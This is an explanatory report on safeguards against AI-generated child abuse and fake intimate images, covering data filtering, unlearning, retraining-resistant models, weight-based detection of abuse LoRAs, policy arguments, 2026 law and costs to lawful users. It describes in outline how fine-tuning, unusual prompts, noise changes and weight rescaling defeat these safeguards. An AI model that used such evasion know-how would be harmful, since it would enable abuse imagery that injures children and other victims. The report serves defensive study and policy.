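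The researchers measure difficulty by the number of attempts because even a low success rate per attempt makes success likely over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A filter that reduced the success rate to one in five would still leave a 93 percent chance of success within 12 attempts.

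Fine-tuning undid most of the remaining protection. After Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on 1,000 pictures of children, getting the image they wanted took about as many prompts as with an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning also worked on a model whose training data had contained no pictures of children. They conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives closed models limited protection and open models none.

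Most people who use open models never fine-tune one, but a single person can fine-tune a model to undo its filter and share the file. How much a filter protects ordinary users therefore depends partly on whether model hubs let that file circulate.

Filtering out sexual images instead might give different results. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter children partly because sexual conduct is harder to define and therefore harder to detect. Kale and colleagues used harmless pictures to show that models can combine concepts they learned separately. They trained models on pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses, but none of blond people wearing glasses. The models could still draw that combination once they had seen enough of each. Removing most examples of a concept may therefore be enough in some cases, but nobody has established how many must be removed from a large commercial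 model's training data.

Developers can use unlearning to suppress an unwanted concept that a model has already learned. They adjust the trained weights, which costs far less than retraining the model. Kamachee and colleagues consider current methods a worthwhile barrier but describe most of them as brittle, because unusual prompts or a little fine-tuning can bring the concept back.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a paper from September, reports that a seemingly removed concept can return without any such effort when the generator starts from a different pattern of random noise. Longer unlearning may damage the model's other abilities, so the paper proposes choosing the noise patterns used during unlearning more carefully. Another September paper, *eval-unlearn* (2026), introduces a common benchmark with nine measures, including resistance to attacks and the quality of ordinary pictures,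 which should make competing methods easier to compare.

Unlearning is more useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users can't retrain it there. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, Civitai uses a form of unlearning to keep its web-based generator from making child abuse material.

In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tried to make an open model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, resist retraining. They alternated between two kinds of training. One used safe pictures in the normal way to preserve the model's general ability. The other used pictures of the unwanted concept to make the model handle them badly and to push its internal responses to them towards random noise. Changing the internal responses matters because a model can stop producing something while keeping the information it needs to relearn it quickly.

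To test explicit content, the researchers divided 40 pornographic images between the defence and a simulated attack. A model treated with an older unlearning method soon produced explicit pictures again. The GIFT model still returned noise or failed pictures after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, and it could still learn harmless subjects. Kamachee and colleagues cite this as resistance for up to 2,500 steps, but that is only the longest run shown, so the defence might last much longer or fail soon afterwards.

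It was weaker for artistic styles. The model could not produce anything like a Van Gogh until about step 600 of retraining. It then began to copy the paintings it was being retrained on, but still could not apply the style to new subjects.

Hobbyists often train for longer than 2,500 steps. Suriyakumar and colleagues found records of training length for 349 adult LoRAs on Civitai. The median was 1,776 steps, but a quarter were trained for 4,000 or more. The comparison is rough because those LoRAs were for Stable Diffusion XL and the number of pictures processed in each step can vary. Even so, an attacker who trained for longer than the published test did would not be doing anything unusual.

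GIFT is also hard to apply to child abuse material, because it needs examples of whatever it is supposed to block and developers generally can't possess abuse images. They could instead stop a model from learning to generate pictures of children or adult sexual content, but either would prevent a lot of lawful fine-tuning. Methods that block only the combination are largely unexplored, according to Kale and colleagues. Abdalla and colleagues handled one concept at a time and don't claim that their method guarantees immunity.

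Researchers working on language models also struggle to compare defences against tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which studies use different attacks and measures. It tests 21 open-weight language models against nine kinds of tampering. Developers of image models need similar tests before they can promise that a safeguard will keep working after release.

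Developers can also delay releasing the weights. Kamachee and colleagues suggest first offering a model as a service, then letting customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, and publishing the weights only after seeing how people try to misuse the model. Until the weights are published, the developer can still fix the model.

### Auditing a model without making illegal images

Hubs need to identify uploads built for abuse, but the descriptions are a poor guide. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 image LoRAs from one large hub. Only 21 percent came with detailed training records, and uploaders can falsify those.

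American law prevents most organisations from testing a suspicious model by running it. Kale and colleagues explain that developers can compare files with fingerprints of known abuse images but generally can't access the images. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold the images but can't generate new ones to test a model. Police can do both, but may lack the money or expertise.

A method that Suriyakumar and colleagues publicised in July 2026 avoids this problem. It classifies a LoRA by how the model's internal layers respond to random noise. The method records the responses at several points as the model removes the noise and averages them over many random starts, without turning the result into a picture.

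WebWire's press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes the method as 100 percent accurate at identifying abuse models. That figure leaves out false alarms, which matter on a large hub, where harmless LoRAs could far outnumber abuse models. Suppose 10,000 uploads include 10 abuse models and the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would flag all 10, along with about 200 harmless models, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct. The hub's staff could not legally check the doubtful cases by generating an image.

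Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against treating the result as near-perfect detection in real use. Their method looks for LoRAs trained directly on abuse material, so it may miss harmful combinations of files that seem harmless separately. It does resist one simple disguise, which is to rescale a LoRA's weights without changing what the file does. When they did this to adult LoRAs, the score of a classifier based on raw weights fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while theirs rose from 0.92 to 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

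Africa and colleagues developed a check that needs less computation because it reads the LoRA file without running the model. It extracts the main direction in which the file changes the base model. For ethical and legal reasons, they tested it only on harmless LoRAs, including ones trained on faces of different ages. It separated the age groups with a score of 0.99 on the same scale. When they hid the training behind a special trigger word, it still recognised the LoRAs trained on children's faces with a score of 0.96. It also produced no confident false alarms among 627 LoRAs for unrelated subjects.

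A LoRA trained on children's faces is not in itself an abuse model, so a working check would need to detect children's faces combined with sexual content. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade their method, and withheld the details. Either detection method could help a hub that wants to remove abuse models, or investigators sorting through a seized disk, but neither will affect people who exchange files on the dark web.

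### Does one unfiltered release cancel everyone else's restraint?

According to what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, once a capable model is available without safeguards, people who want abusive images will use it. Safeguards in other models then inconvenience ordinary users and protect nobody. In the formula, *s* equals 1 and the harm averted is zero.

Dark-web offenders still recommend Stable Diffusion 1.5 to beginners, years after its release. Deleting models from a hub also did not stop members of one message board from sharing most of the sexual models they linked to.

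Kamachee and colleagues answer that many other people won't go to that much trouble. Many perpetrators are minors, and a few extra steps may be enough to discourage them. Safeguards can also prevent accidental harm, keep abusive uses from becoming normal and make it easier for the law to target people who deliberately remove protections.

The point about minors is convincing for services that young people use directly, but less so for safeguards in a model's weights, because a teenager who uses a nudify app never handles the weights. The app's operator does, and has the skill and a financial reason to find an unfiltered model. Extra steps for teenagers have to come mainly from the places where they find and use the apps.

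Safeguards in new models can still limit what those operators offer, because an older model may not be an equivalent substitute. The formula can include this by adding *q*, the harm people do with the substitute as a share of the harm they would have done with the new model:

**Harm averted = H × b × (1 − s × q)**

In the committed-offender example, setting *q* at 0.7 raises the number of images averted from 100 to the equivalent of 670. The value 0.7 is another assumption, but there is evidence that quality matters. A senior analyst at the IWF said in March 2026 that users of abuse material praise every new development in generative AI for making scenes more realistic, severe or immersive. Dark-web offenders now favour Flux as well as the older Stable Diffusion models, so at least some of them switch when a better model appears.

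For a fake nude of a classmate, *q* is probably close to 1, because a picture made with old software can humiliate her just as badly. *q* is probably lower for long videos with sound, which older open models can't produce as well.

A better model's safeguards also lose value when somebody releases an unfiltered model of similar quality. If that takes six months, the safeguards have provided six months of added protection. Each developer's safeguards prevent more harm when all the makers of comparable models use them, because blocked users have fewer good alternatives. One company can undo much of this benefit by releasing an unfiltered model, though only from the release date onwards.

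Kamachee and colleagues add that early releases shape people's later habits. For example, they note that people still use models trained on the original LAION-5B dataset, although LAION has since released a cleaned version. This is a good reason to be careful before a first release, but it also suggests that later fixes are unlikely to undo the effects of past releases.

### The piracy analogy

Kamachee and colleagues support their argument about extra steps by comparing abusive models with pirated films and music. They cite a 2023 Hudson Institute article by Smith, which reports that legal sales rise by 11 to 14 percent when search engines remove links to pirated copies.

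The percentage fall in piracy can differ from 11 to 14 percent because it depends on how many illegal downloads people make for each legal purchase. Suppose they make 300 illegal downloads for every 100 legal purchases. If purchases rise by 12 and each extra purchase replaces one illegal download, piracy falls by 4 percent. With 50 illegal downloads for every 100 purchases, the same rise would mean a 24 percent fall.

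People can also get a pirated film legally, whereas a user blocked from making a fake nude of a colleague has no lawful substitute and must give up or find another tool. Sales figures can't show how many would do each. Blocking could be more effective than it is against piracy, because some people may drop the idea, or less effective, because no legal option draws them away from illegal tools.

The studies Kamachee and colleagues cite concern search results, so they are more relevant to hubs and app stores than to model training. Someone who pirates films has to find each one, while someone who downloads a model once can make any number of images with it. Search restrictions would therefore affect users of hosted apps repeatedly, but people with a private copy only at the start. The piracy analogy supports the modest claim that many people take the easiest route even when another remains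 open, but it can't be used to estimate *s*.

### Other points of control

Developers are only one of several groups that can interrupt the making of abusive images.

| Point of control | Whom it can stop | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Service filters | Everyone who uses that service | Reworded requests, other services or private copies |
| Model hubs | People who browse for models or use hosted tools | Archives and copies with meaningless names |
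| Payment firms | Businesses that depend on card payments | Other ways to pay, or free tools |
| App stores | People looking for a phone app | Websites, or apps with innocent descriptions |
| Criminal law | People and companies that investigators can identify and reach | Anonymity and operators in other countries |

Service filters have the clearest evidence in their favour. ChatGPT and Gemini refused the requests in Reuters' tests, and public abuse with Grok fell within days of X's restrictions. A filter also works no matter how skilled other members of a customer's forum are at retraining models. But the operator must be willing to use it, and nudify apps make money by refusing very little.

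Payment firms and app stores can put pressure on operators who won't act voluntarily. Civitai removed all its models of real people, including harmless ones, in the same month that its card processor stopped serving it. App stores can make nudify apps harder to find without knowing which models they run. Payment firms and app stores can't do much about a free tool on a private computer.

Hubs can act on both hosted tools and downloadable files. Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of general-purpose image models, many of which run on a phone or laptop. But they considered it "feasible and warranted" to crack down on versions tailored to NCII. The new auditing methods would make this easier, and AI Forensics has shown that a host can automatically test whether its apps undress people in images.

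Social platforms can limit the spread of an image after somebody makes it. Kapoor and colleagues mention Stop NCII, a service that coordinates the removal of known intimate images from several platforms. Matching can block reposts of those images, but it can't detect a newly generated one.

Each of these measures affects how much harm the others prevent, because it changes how easily blocked users can switch to another tool. A filter on one popular app prevents more harm when the app store has already removed the obvious alternatives than when the next search result offers the same service with no checks.

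### The law in December 2026

Britain has gone furthest in targeting the tools themselves. In February 2025 the government announced an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In November 2025 it proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety groups to test models without breaking the law. Both were in the bill that Parliament has since passed as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Passing the Act did not by itself start any tests, because different parts of a British Act often take effect on different dates and ministers must first authorise the testers.

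The offence could apply where service filters can't, because police could act on a LoRA designed for abuse that they found on someone's disk, without proving which images it had made. The offence presumably wouldn't cover an ordinary base model, since its developer didn't design it for abuse.

Allowing outside bodies to test models does not require companies to make them safe. In March 2026 the IWF welcomed the plan to let bodies like itself run tests, but asked the government to require companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before release. In a survey of 2,204 British adults published at the same time, 78 percent agreed that companies should have to test products for AI-related harms before releasing them.

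Britain has separate offences for nudify tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on 15 October 2026, gives police guidance on these offences. "Purported intimate image" is the legal term for a fake intimate image.

In November, DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) said that new laws would make platforms remove users as soon as they share abuse material. The same month, Ofcom proposed tougher rules for platforms on such material, including AI-generated images, with fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). These measures may reduce sharing, but they don't control what people generate at home.

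Under the EU ban that took effect on 2 December, a model's safeguards help determine whether its provider can lawfully offer it there. If the courts decide that adding a LoRA is not a "significant technical modification", developers might need to make their models resist retraining, which no published method does reliably.

The ban regulates AI systems and does not itself make it a crime to possess a particular image. In 2026, the IWF also called for EU action when it released its figures for the first half of the year.

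The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to have a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the Act covers only publication, it doesn't prohibit developers from releasing models that can make such images.

Some state laws apply to developers. Kamachee and colleagues cite Arkansas's Act 827, from April 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue a provider or developer whose image generator produced a deepfake and lacked "reasonable safeguards". Safeguards could therefore be worth more to a developer than the harm they avert, because they might also protect it from liability.

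### What safeguards cost lawful users

Filters remove lawful material along with their targets. After Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children from the training data, their models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and requests for a woman or a mother were less likely to produce a young woman. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI researchers removed every picture of a person and could not get the model to draw people at all, which would make it useless for much ordinary art.

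Sexual content isn't always abusive. Kamachee and colleagues accept that adults could have consensual and ethical uses for models that generate it. Kale and colleagues give medical images of children as an example of legitimate material that a system may have trouble separating from harmful content.

People choose open models mainly because they can adapt them, and resistance to retraining can interfere with that. Abdalla and colleagues found that IMMA, an earlier method, blocked explicit content but also made the model much worse at learning harmless subjects. GIFT did better, but they warn that it may still reduce quality when safe and unsafe pictures look alike, and that people could use such methods to censor legitimate creative work.

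Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work. Kapoor and colleagues explain that companies often retire closed models, so others cannot repeat experiments on them, and that built-in filters can make some studies impossible. Suriyakumar and colleagues could examine the internals of Stable Diffusion and Flux only because the weights were public. If developers had kept all such models closed, outsiders would have had fewer models to misuse but also fewer chances to study how to protect them.

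Large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily. The best methods for detecting children in training data need substantial computing power, and a staged release requires a company to run a service before sharing its model. Kamachee and colleagues warn that small developers and academics may find staged release particularly difficult. If only large companies could afford the required safeguards, they would also gain more control over what everyone else can create.

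Mistakes in a model are harder to correct than mistakes in a service. If an app's filter wrongly blocks medical pictures, the operator can adjust it for every user. A developer that removed too much from its training data has to retrain or repair the model and then persuade people to download the new version.
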